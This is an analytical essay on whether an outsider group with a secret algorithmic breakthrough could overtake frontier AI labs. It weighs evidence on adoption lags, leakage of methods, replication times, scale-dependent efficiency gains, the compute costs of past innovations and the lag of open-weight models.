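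Labs can also hire an idea's inventors or buy their company, as Google did with the AlexNet team. This gives the lab unwritten know-how and can keep it from rivals. Labs can sometimes get inventors' help without employing them. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who developed Mamba, worked with Nvidia researchers on a 2024 study of Mamba-based models, which the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) cites.

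### What the table leaves out

All seven ideas in the table were taken up by large labs, so it can't show whether those labs are overlooking a brilliant idea today. Barnett's list has the same weakness, since it covers only innovations that made it into successful models. Both may make large labs look more alert than they are. Epoch AI suggests that these labs may stick to what they know works, and so miss unusual ideas, because their training runs are so large that a failed gamble is very expensive. Labs with less compute have more reason to gamble on an idea that could save a lot of it.

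Other ideas did succeed, but only after years of neglect. OpenAI succeeded with diffusion models in 2021, six years after they were introduced but only about a year after academics had used them to produce sharp images. The AlexNet lag also looks short partly because of its starting point. Rosenberg traces networks of that type to Yann LeCun's work in the late 1990s, and counting from then would make the lag about 15 years. The table mostly measures how fast large labs react once an idea looks good, and is little help in estimating how long a good idea can be overlooked.

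Recent lags are also hard to measure, because closed labs no longer describe their methods. OpenAI made an exception in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists rotary embedding and FlashAttention among the methods used. OpenAI's lags were therefore at most 54 months for rotary embedding and 39 months for FlashAttention, and probably much shorter. FlashAttention was free and Meta was already using it, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI did without it for more than three years.

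This secrecy also affects the last four rows of the table, where the first documented users are Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot. None of these is usually counted among the safety-focused labs. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may have taken up any of these ideas within weeks without telling anyone, or may have rejected some of them.

### What if the outsider keeps the idea secret?

Every lag in the table starts on the day an idea became public, so the table is evidence only about how long labs take to copy a method once they can see it. An outsider who publishes nothing stays ahead for that long plus however long the method stays secret.

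If the labs could copy an outsider's method within weeks, the outsider's lead would last little longer than the secret. This could happen with a method like GRPO, which a lab can apply to a model it already has. It is much less likely with a method that requires a new model. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who instantly understood a rival's innovations would still have to do a new training run, which might take, for example, three months.

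If the lag were nine months, the outsider would have time for three consecutive three-month training runs, but the large labs would keep improving their own methods meanwhile. Epoch AI's best guess is that the field as a whole makes tenfold progress in efficiency a year, or about 5.6-fold in nine months. If the secret method gave a fivefold gain and the outsider made no further progress, the labs would match that efficiency within nine months without copying the method, and they would still have far more chips. The estimate is very uncertain, though. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, efficiency doubles each year, which is a gain of only 1.7-fold in nine months.

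If large labs took years to adopt an outside idea, the group behind it could use that time to raise money, rent chips and recover from several failures. But the ideas known to have waited that long didn't look very good at the time. Early diffusion models made worse pictures than their rivals, and early neural translation was too slow to use. The people behind these ideas had promising methods that still needed a lot of work, rather than powerful systems that everyone else was ignoring. The AlexNet team did have something that clearly worked, and four companies were soon bidding for it.

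Diffusion was neglected for years, but an outsider with a method that already works would need secrecy to stay years ahead. Secrecy stops the labs from reading the paper or copying the code, but they can still hire a member of the group, buy the company, or find the method on their own. If the outsider released an impressive product, the labs would learn that such a product was possible, even if they didn't know how it worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one had.

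Hiding the method also makes it harder to raise money. The Toronto team got $44 million and jobs at Google because it had publicly shown what its network could do. A small group that shows nobody its results will have trouble paying for chips, though a state or a rich backer could pay for the work without publicity. We can't tell from the history of published ideas how long such a secret would last, because that history leaves out any idea that stayed secret.

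## Do ideas spread more easily than computing power?

Methods are unusually hard to guard, and an outsider with a secret method loses any head start soon after the secret gets out. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. A trained model is a large file that a company can keep on a few well-protected servers. But a method is knowledge, so anyone who understands it can take it with them when they leave.

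### Why methods leak

RAND, an American research organisation, consulted 20 specialists in AI and security about how a company could protect what it knows about building AI. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues describe 44 ways an adversary could get this knowledge, many of which involve no hacking. The specialists thought even weak adversaries could learn a lot through people, for example from an employee who says too much at a conference.

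Even very valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party. A method also exists in several places at once, such as code on laptops, internal documents, slides for managers and the memories of everyone who works on it, so protecting one of these does little good if the others are unprotected.

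Other people can also have the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give their owners an advantage for only a few weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on how much the product reveals about the method. Anyone can notice that a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, but a trick that makes training a little cheaper may not be visible in the product at all.

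A small group has one advantage over a frontier lab in that fewer people know its secret. RAND's main advice to large developers is to divide up knowledge so that few employees have all of it. The strictest versions involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Ten people who trust each other could get some of the same protection without these measures, at least until they needed to hire, raise money or rent chips.

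### How quickly rivals copied earlier breakthroughs

Rivals have usually needed months to match a breakthrough, even when its inventors held back the details.

| Original | What rivals had to go on | Later model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | A published paper | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | A published paper | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2020) | The broad design | University of Washington's RoseTTAFold | 7 months |
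| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | The product, without the full method | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the academics who built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the details of its training. They published on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind released its full paper. RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2, with an average score on a standard contest that Ho puts at about 80%, against 90%. The academics needed only 64 chips for four weeks.

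The history of o1 suggests how long a lab can keep a method secret. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, writes that OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, so as far as anyone knows, it had the method to itself for at least ten months. After the release, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Ho has heard, but only by word of mouth, that Anthropic did it in about two weeks. Secrecy before the release seems to have given OpenAI a longer lead than the difficulty of copying did afterwards. An outsider could hope for a similar lead, but this is only one case, and rumours about the project circulated for most of those ten months.

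GPT-3 took longer to spread, even though OpenAI had published a paper about it. Ben Cottier, who later co-wrote the 2023 count of innovations, examined why in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but they didn't know how useful it would be until they saw GPT-3. Smaller groups could read the same paper but couldn't afford the compute. EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind GPT-NeoX-20B, tried to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips. Meta succeeded in May 2022. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with roughly $12 million for the original, and much of the saving came from better chips.

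Rich labs may be able to use outsiders' ideas more easily than outsiders can use the labs' ideas, because a rich lab already has everything else it needs, including the chips that an outsider would still have to get.

Cottier guesses that even if OpenAI hadn't published its work on GPT-3, another developer would have built a similar model in about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

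### How much do insiders know that others don't?

Another measure of how well the labs keep their secrets is how much a researcher would learn by joining one. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that an employee now knows roughly what a well-connected outsider will know in 2.5 months. Employees whom Shlegeris asked gave similar answers.

The figure is low partly because the labs seem to have few important secrets about algorithms. They have had some, such as the method behind o1 and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between model size and training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew those laws before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris suspects there are fewer such secrets today, but expects the gap to grow if one company pulls far ahead and no longer feels pressure to release its best models.

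The estimate is probably too low for someone who wants to build a rival model. It concerns information that helps make AI safe, much of which doesn't depend on the details of training, but a competitor would care a great deal about those details. Shlegeris also talks to employees of the labs all the time, so a researcher without those contacts would have more to learn.

### Are secrets worth more than chips?

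In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the labs' coming discoveries would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He reasoned that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, so a lab with methods several years ahead would have the equivalent of 10 to 100 times more compute than its rivals.

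Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to pull away from everyone else unless their secrets leaked, because they had stopped publishing and were working on whatever would come after simply training larger models. He thought their security was so poor that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. But he also thought the secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. Some trading firms, for example, keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation.

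Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in mid-2026. He was right that a major new method was coming, as OpenAI released o1 later in 2024. But developers of open-weight models are still only months behind the leading labs. This counts against the idea that secret methods would soon be worth a hundredfold advantage in compute, unless the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The small gap doesn't show whether they leaked, because rivals could also have kept up by working out the methods themselves or by training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

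There is better evidence on what secret methods were worth in the years just before. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

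$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ depends on which of three periods the model came out in. If everybody's models get better over time at the same compute, $\delta_t$ goes up, and this measures shared progress. The term $\nu_j$ depends on the developer. If one company's models keep beating others of the same size and age, the company has some "secret sauce". Whatever is left over, $\varepsilon$, belongs to the individual model.

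Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Company advantages explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and shared progress only 3% to 10%. Shared progress can be large and still explain little of the variation, because a method that everyone has can't explain why one model beats another of the same age. Between the first period and the last, shared progress had the same effect as a roughly 7.5-fold increase in compute ($10^{\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{0.692/0.789}$).

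Nearly all of this gain had occurred by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Perhaps the labs shared less of their progress after that as they became more secretive. Progress may also have moved to reasoning models, which the study leaves out.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more than secrets. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best of the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Compute accounted for 88% of GPT-4.5's performance. Company advantages were mainly in smaller, cheaper models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This gap doesn't necessarily come from secret algorithms, because the estimate of company advantages also includes better training data and the use of stronger models to train weaker ones.

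This is discouraging for outsiders, since even a 61-fold advantage is small beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute. But the study describes ordinary progress, because it leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, and so misses the nearest thing to a breakthrough in those years. When Mertens and colleagues included these models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

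### Could a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Ho asks whether clever methods could make up for having a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. Some companies have even less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. These approaches close the gap only if they help the lab more than they help the leaders.

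A shortage of compute does encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, came up with latent attention and GRPO while using far less compute than the leading American labs. But invention also takes compute. Labs use most of theirs for experiments, so a richer lab can try more ideas and check which still work on a large model. Some methods also save more compute on larger models. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Ho thinks the richer labs are, if anything, likely to invent faster. This fits the record of the current paradigm, in which outsiders contributed many improvements but few of the largest.

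Frontier labs and poorer labs can copy each other's ideas. A poorer lab can hire people from a frontier lab, listen to gossip, or reconstruct a method from hints. Frontier labs can do the same, and poorer labs often make this easy by publishing papers and weights. Many researchers also move from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot.

Copying also saves less work than it might seem to. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace those experiments. Ho also mentions an economic study of research spillovers between companies, which found that when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by only 2% to 3%. That isn't directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest an effect large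 enough to offset a tenfold gap.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the poorer lab more because it has stronger models to learn from. DeepSeek used it to pass some of the ability of its R1 model to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. DeepSeek needed around 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, for the distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its model Claude. Ho roughly estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens.

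But a distilled model may do well on the tests its developers had in mind and badly on other tasks. The owner of the stronger model can also keep it private or sell it only to chosen customers. And the poorer lab probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

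Ho doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a poorer lab catch up. But the large labs would then have reason to copy that lab. If it sold access to its model, they could distil from the model, hire the lab's staff and run its method on ten times as many chips. The lab would do better to use the model privately, as in the lone-group scenario.

### What doesn't spread

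Someone who knows a method may still be unable to use it. A large training run can fail in many ways, and people learn to deal with these failures mostly through practice. Cottier estimated in 2022 how far money could replace this experience. With about $10 million for compute, a developer could have replicated GPT-3 with around four people who had a combined two years or so of full-time experience training large models, because the budget would have covered some failed attempts. With about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to do it.

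Training data also spreads less easily than methods. Developers who release a model's weights usually keep the mix of data and the results of their experiments to themselves, especially the failed ones. Shlegeris believes OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough for massive gains. A competitor who hadn't heard this might have spent months and a great deal of compute finding out.

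Chips spread most slowly of all. Copying an idea costs almost nothing, while a second data centre costs about as much as the first. Governments can also restrict chip sales, as the United States does for China, although buyers get around this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. A thief can run a stolen trained model straight away, but needs compute, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief could still sell the method to someone who has all three.

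Some methods need far fewer chips because they improve a model that somebody else has already pretrained. RAND's examples include further training on a small set of examples and software that helps a model use tools or check its work. Small teams and even individuals could apply these methods to an open-weight model. A breakthrough of this kind could spread to thousands of people almost as soon as somebody published it.

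### How far behind are open-weight models?

How dangerous that would be depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the best-known open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

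Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026, up from three in its earlier comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of CAISI's nine tests used questions that developers hadn't been able to see, so a model was less likely to score well just because it had trained on similar material.

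Hacking is the dangerous skill with the best data. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag for a later model, GLM-5.3.

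On the hardest tasks, the gap is larger than a lag of a few months might suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

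These are lags in model capability, which is only a rough guide to how fast ideas spread. Distillation can raise an open-weight model's score without its developers learning how the stronger model works, and the leading labs may have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased model. In either case, the lag in ideas would be longer than the lag in scores. But if a developer knows all the same methods and has fewer chips, its models will still score lower, so the lag in ideas would be shorter than the lag in scores.

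Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models to up to nine months. Even then, an outsider with a new method could start from a free model about as good as the best one on sale nine months earlier.

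## Does an outsider's idea pay off without large compute?

An outsider with a new method and a free open-weight model still has far fewer chips than a frontier lab. How much this matters depends on how much compute the method saves, and on whether it saves more for developers who already have a lot of compute.

### How large a gain would an outsider need?

If the old method uses compute $C$, the new method gets the same result with $C/f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the compute-equivalent gain.

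Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and an outsider has 1, and the gain is the same at every scale. The table shows how many units the old method would need to match each of them.

| Gain | Outsider, new method | Lab, old method | Lab, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

A tenfold gain in efficiency would be a very big discovery, but an outsider with a hundredth of a lab's compute would still have only a tenth of the lab's effective compute. The outsider would need a gain of more than 100-fold to overtake the lab, and would fall 100-fold behind again once the lab adopted the idea.

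If the gain varies with scale, the relevant value is the gain at the lab's compute, $f(100)$, because the outsider has to match what the lab can do with the old method. The outsider can't measure $f(100)$, since training a model with the old method for comparison would take 100 units of compute. It can only measure $f(1)$ and guess $f(100)$ from that. If the gain grows with compute, the outsider is closer to overtaking the lab than it would conclude from its own tests, but copying the idea would also help the lab more.

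### Why small models improved so little

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight or nine months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. If this gain applied at every scale, small groups would have benefited as much as large ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gain to particular inventions, but they couldn't account for most of it at small scale. They took a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Rotary embedding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original way of marking word positions. A newer formula inside each processing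 unit reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training adjusts the weights, made less than a 5% difference.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 gives a gain of a factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts aren't designed for that engine, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

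Replacing the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, with the transformer brought the total gain to 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements, the gain was still below 100.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

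$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, and 1.9 is the part of that error that no model could avoid. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

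Setting the two curves equal gives a gain that grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, or about 3.6-fold for every hundredfold increase in compute. In the example above, an outsider with a method like this would need a gain of only about 28-fold at its own scale to catch up with a lab that kept the old method, because the gain at the lab's scale would then be about 100-fold. But if the lab switched too, its lead would grow, and the old method would need about 600 times as much compute to match the lab as to match the outsider, instead of 100 times.

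The other scale-dependent change was the switch from OpenAI's Kaplan scaling laws to the Chinchilla scaling laws. Developers who followed the Kaplan laws put most of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more training data. This wasted little compute at the scale of OpenAI's original experiments but a lot in larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, the natural way to divide up factors that multiply. At $10^{16}$ operations, the gain over roughly a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement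 that Moore's law would give over ten years.

On this evidence, the developers with the most compute got most of the benefit from better methods, so an outsider can't assume that a small model will improve as much as frontier models are reported to have done.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because the researchers extended the curves to at least ten thousand times the compute of their experiments. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the result at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed for ICML 2026 gave 6,930, about twice the current figure. The scale-dependent share is more stable, and the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation. The starting figure of 22,000 is uncertain too, because Epoch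 AI warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the main finding and estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, better learning algorithms have given a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. One check on this is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and hardware-specific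 engineering tricks (2.5-fold).

Byrnes acknowledges never having trained a language model. The first version of the essay gave a gain of only threefold to fivefold, which Byrnes raised after readers objected. One reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of the more than 40 innovations the field had produced, and that a newer training procedure called Muon gives about a twofold gain by itself. One of the study's researchers replied that it covers only the period up to mid-2023. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which other researchers consider equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although they cost more to run.

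If Byrnes is roughly right, an outsider's secret method might stay valuable for longer than it would if progress were tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. With ordinary improvements in learning algorithms of 30% a year, labs would need about six years to match a fivefold gain. But the labs would also keep improving their data and buying more chips, and an outsider would struggle to keep up with either.

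### Can a small group tell that it has found something?

Tests on a small group's machines might even make a scale-dependent method look harmful. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the most valuable methods tend to be scale-dependent. From published results, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer, but only about a 1.7-fold gain each from layer normalisation and rotary embedding, which they think help at any scale. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain to scale-dependent methods in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

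The team's own experiments weakly support this. The team trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured the gain from each method.

| Method | Expected to need scale? | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
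| Layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute. Sparse attention, which connects each word to only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention both wasted less in the larger model. But neither beat the standard method at either size, so the experiments can't show that they help at scale. The methods that were supposed to help at any scale lost much of their benefit in the larger model. With only two model sizes, and training runs that stopped early, it is hard to interpret these results.

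Multi-query attention is also a poor test case, because its main purpose is to make a finished model faster. It reduces how much the model has to store about earlier words, and in the original experiments it made one stage of text generation 12 times as fast. Anyone who understands the method can work out, without training a large model, that the memory saving matters more for large models.

The transformer is the best argument against Josephson's conclusion. Barnett calculates that all the experiments in the original paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could run them in little more than a day. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that an early-style transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM in very small models. This may not hold for every task, since Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more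 efficient than transformers at small scale. Still, a small group could have discovered that the transformer was a big improvement, even if it couldn't have known how big.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes the related objection that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a real obstacle for most university groups, but a well-funded startup can afford it. At about $3 per chip-hour, the price implied by Byrnes's nanochat figures, 100 H100s cost around $7,300 a day.

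### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

Even experts with plenty of published results disagree about how much a scale-dependent method is worth. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each piece of text, so it can have a huge number of parameters without needing much more calculation per word. Many leading open-weight models use this design.

Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier comparisons, count mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a sevenfold to elevenfold gain. Their lower figure comes from a Google experiment that held the amount of calculation per word constant. Their higher figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well, but the models also differed in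 their data, chips and other methods, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of mixture-of-experts alone.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two further studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other a gain of 20 at only $10^{20}$. These estimates conflict, but if the gain does grow with compute, then Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much of past progress depended on scale.

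The design also has a memory requirement that $f(C)$ doesn't capture, because the whole model has to fit in memory even though only a small part of it is active at a time. A small group may be able to pay for the operations such a model needs but still lack the machines to hold it.

### Do larger labs find these methods anyway?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much efficiency gains depended on larger training runs. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations, with nearly all of that gain coming from the switch to transformers.

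Forethought concludes that growing compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM at today's scale, perhaps by 100-fold instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one. A researcher at a large lab wouldn't need much insight to notice the improvement. Labs that keep scaling up may therefore independently discover a method that an outsider hopes to keep secret.

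Forethought argues that a regulatory cap on the size of training runs would work better than people thought, because methods would improve more slowly under the cap. Trying to hold back research while compute keeps growing would work worse, because the new methods would become more and more obvious.

These conclusions rest mostly on evidence from pre-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward it, and small models often can't. Nobody has measured $f(C)$ for this kind of training.

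Some methods work better at small scale than at large scale. Forethought cites research in which removing low-quality training data helped at low compute but did harm at high compute. Large labs would have no reason to copy such a method, so an outsider could keep it to itself. But it wouldn't help the outsider overtake them, because it would make results worse at their scale.

### Discovering an idea costs much less than using it

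Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments behind each of the 36 pre-training innovations on the list. The table shows some of them, with a rough cost at today's prices, assuming $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed.

| Method | Year | Operations used | Rough cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | $20 |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $80 |
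| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | $1 \times 10^{20}$ | $200 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $1,300 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | $220,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $330,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $810,000 |

Barnett found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, would have prevented only about half of these innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have prevented about half. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation or to spread it over many chips. But testing some of those takes many chips for a short time.

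Excluding innovations that needed hardly any operations, the typical cost in dollars has almost doubled every year. The compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. All eight innovations from 2024 took more operations than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed. If the trend continues, the median compute in 2028 will be $10^{24}$ operations, or about $2 million at today's prices, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Few university groups could pay for that, though many startups could.

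We can't infer from these figures how little compute a determined outsider would need. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the researchers used more compute in total, including on ideas that failed. Some methods also needed further tests at larger scale before anyone could rely on them. But large companies may use thousands of chips simply because they have them. DeepSeek and Meta produced most of the innovations from 2024, and a poorer group might have found some of them with smaller experiments. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller tests, stop bad ones earlier and look for different kinds of methods.

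Using an idea at scale can take far more compute than discovering it. Training GPT-4 took at least 250,000 times as many operations as all the experiments in the original transformer paper. A small group that invented the transformer in 2017 and kept it secret would have had an excellent translation program, but it couldn't have built anything like GPT-4 without a great deal of money and chips. Acquiring them would have led others to ask about their purpose.

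DeepSeek-V3 is a more encouraging example for outsiders, since it matched Llama 3.1 with about a tenth of the chip-hours. But the final training run alone still took 2.8 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that comes to more than $8 million, far more than a small group could afford.

An outsider who starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training, and post-training has usually needed much less compute. The difference is shrinking as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, but within the current paradigm, a new post-training method is probably the outsider's best chance of a breakthrough that needs little compute.

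### What if the new paradigm is completely different?

All of this evidence comes from neural networks, mostly ones that learn to predict text. Even the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest change it covers, kept the same basic way of learning from the same kind of data. A new paradigm might learn differently, or be good at things that a text-prediction score doesn't measure. One big change of architecture also isn't enough to show how the gain from the next one would vary with compute.

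The formula breaks down if the old method stops improving at some level of performance. No amount of compute will then take it further, so $f(C)$ is undefined for a new method that exceeds that level. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition. This is close to the best case for an outsider, because the lab's 100-fold advantage would be useless until the lab adopted the new method. Anyone who expects language models to reach such a limit soon therefore has more reason to worry about outsiders than someone who expects scaling to keep working.

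Once the lab switched to the new method, its extra chips would normally give it an advantage again. That advantage would be much smaller if the method needed so little compute that an outsider already had enough.

Byrnes expects a new paradigm that doesn't depend on training data for its abilities and needs very little compute to reach human-level intelligence, so researchers could test ideas much faster than they can now. Byrnes also thinks the history of language models supports the view that AI researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach and the available hardware allow. If so, whoever found the right new approach wouldn't need many years of refinement to make it powerful.

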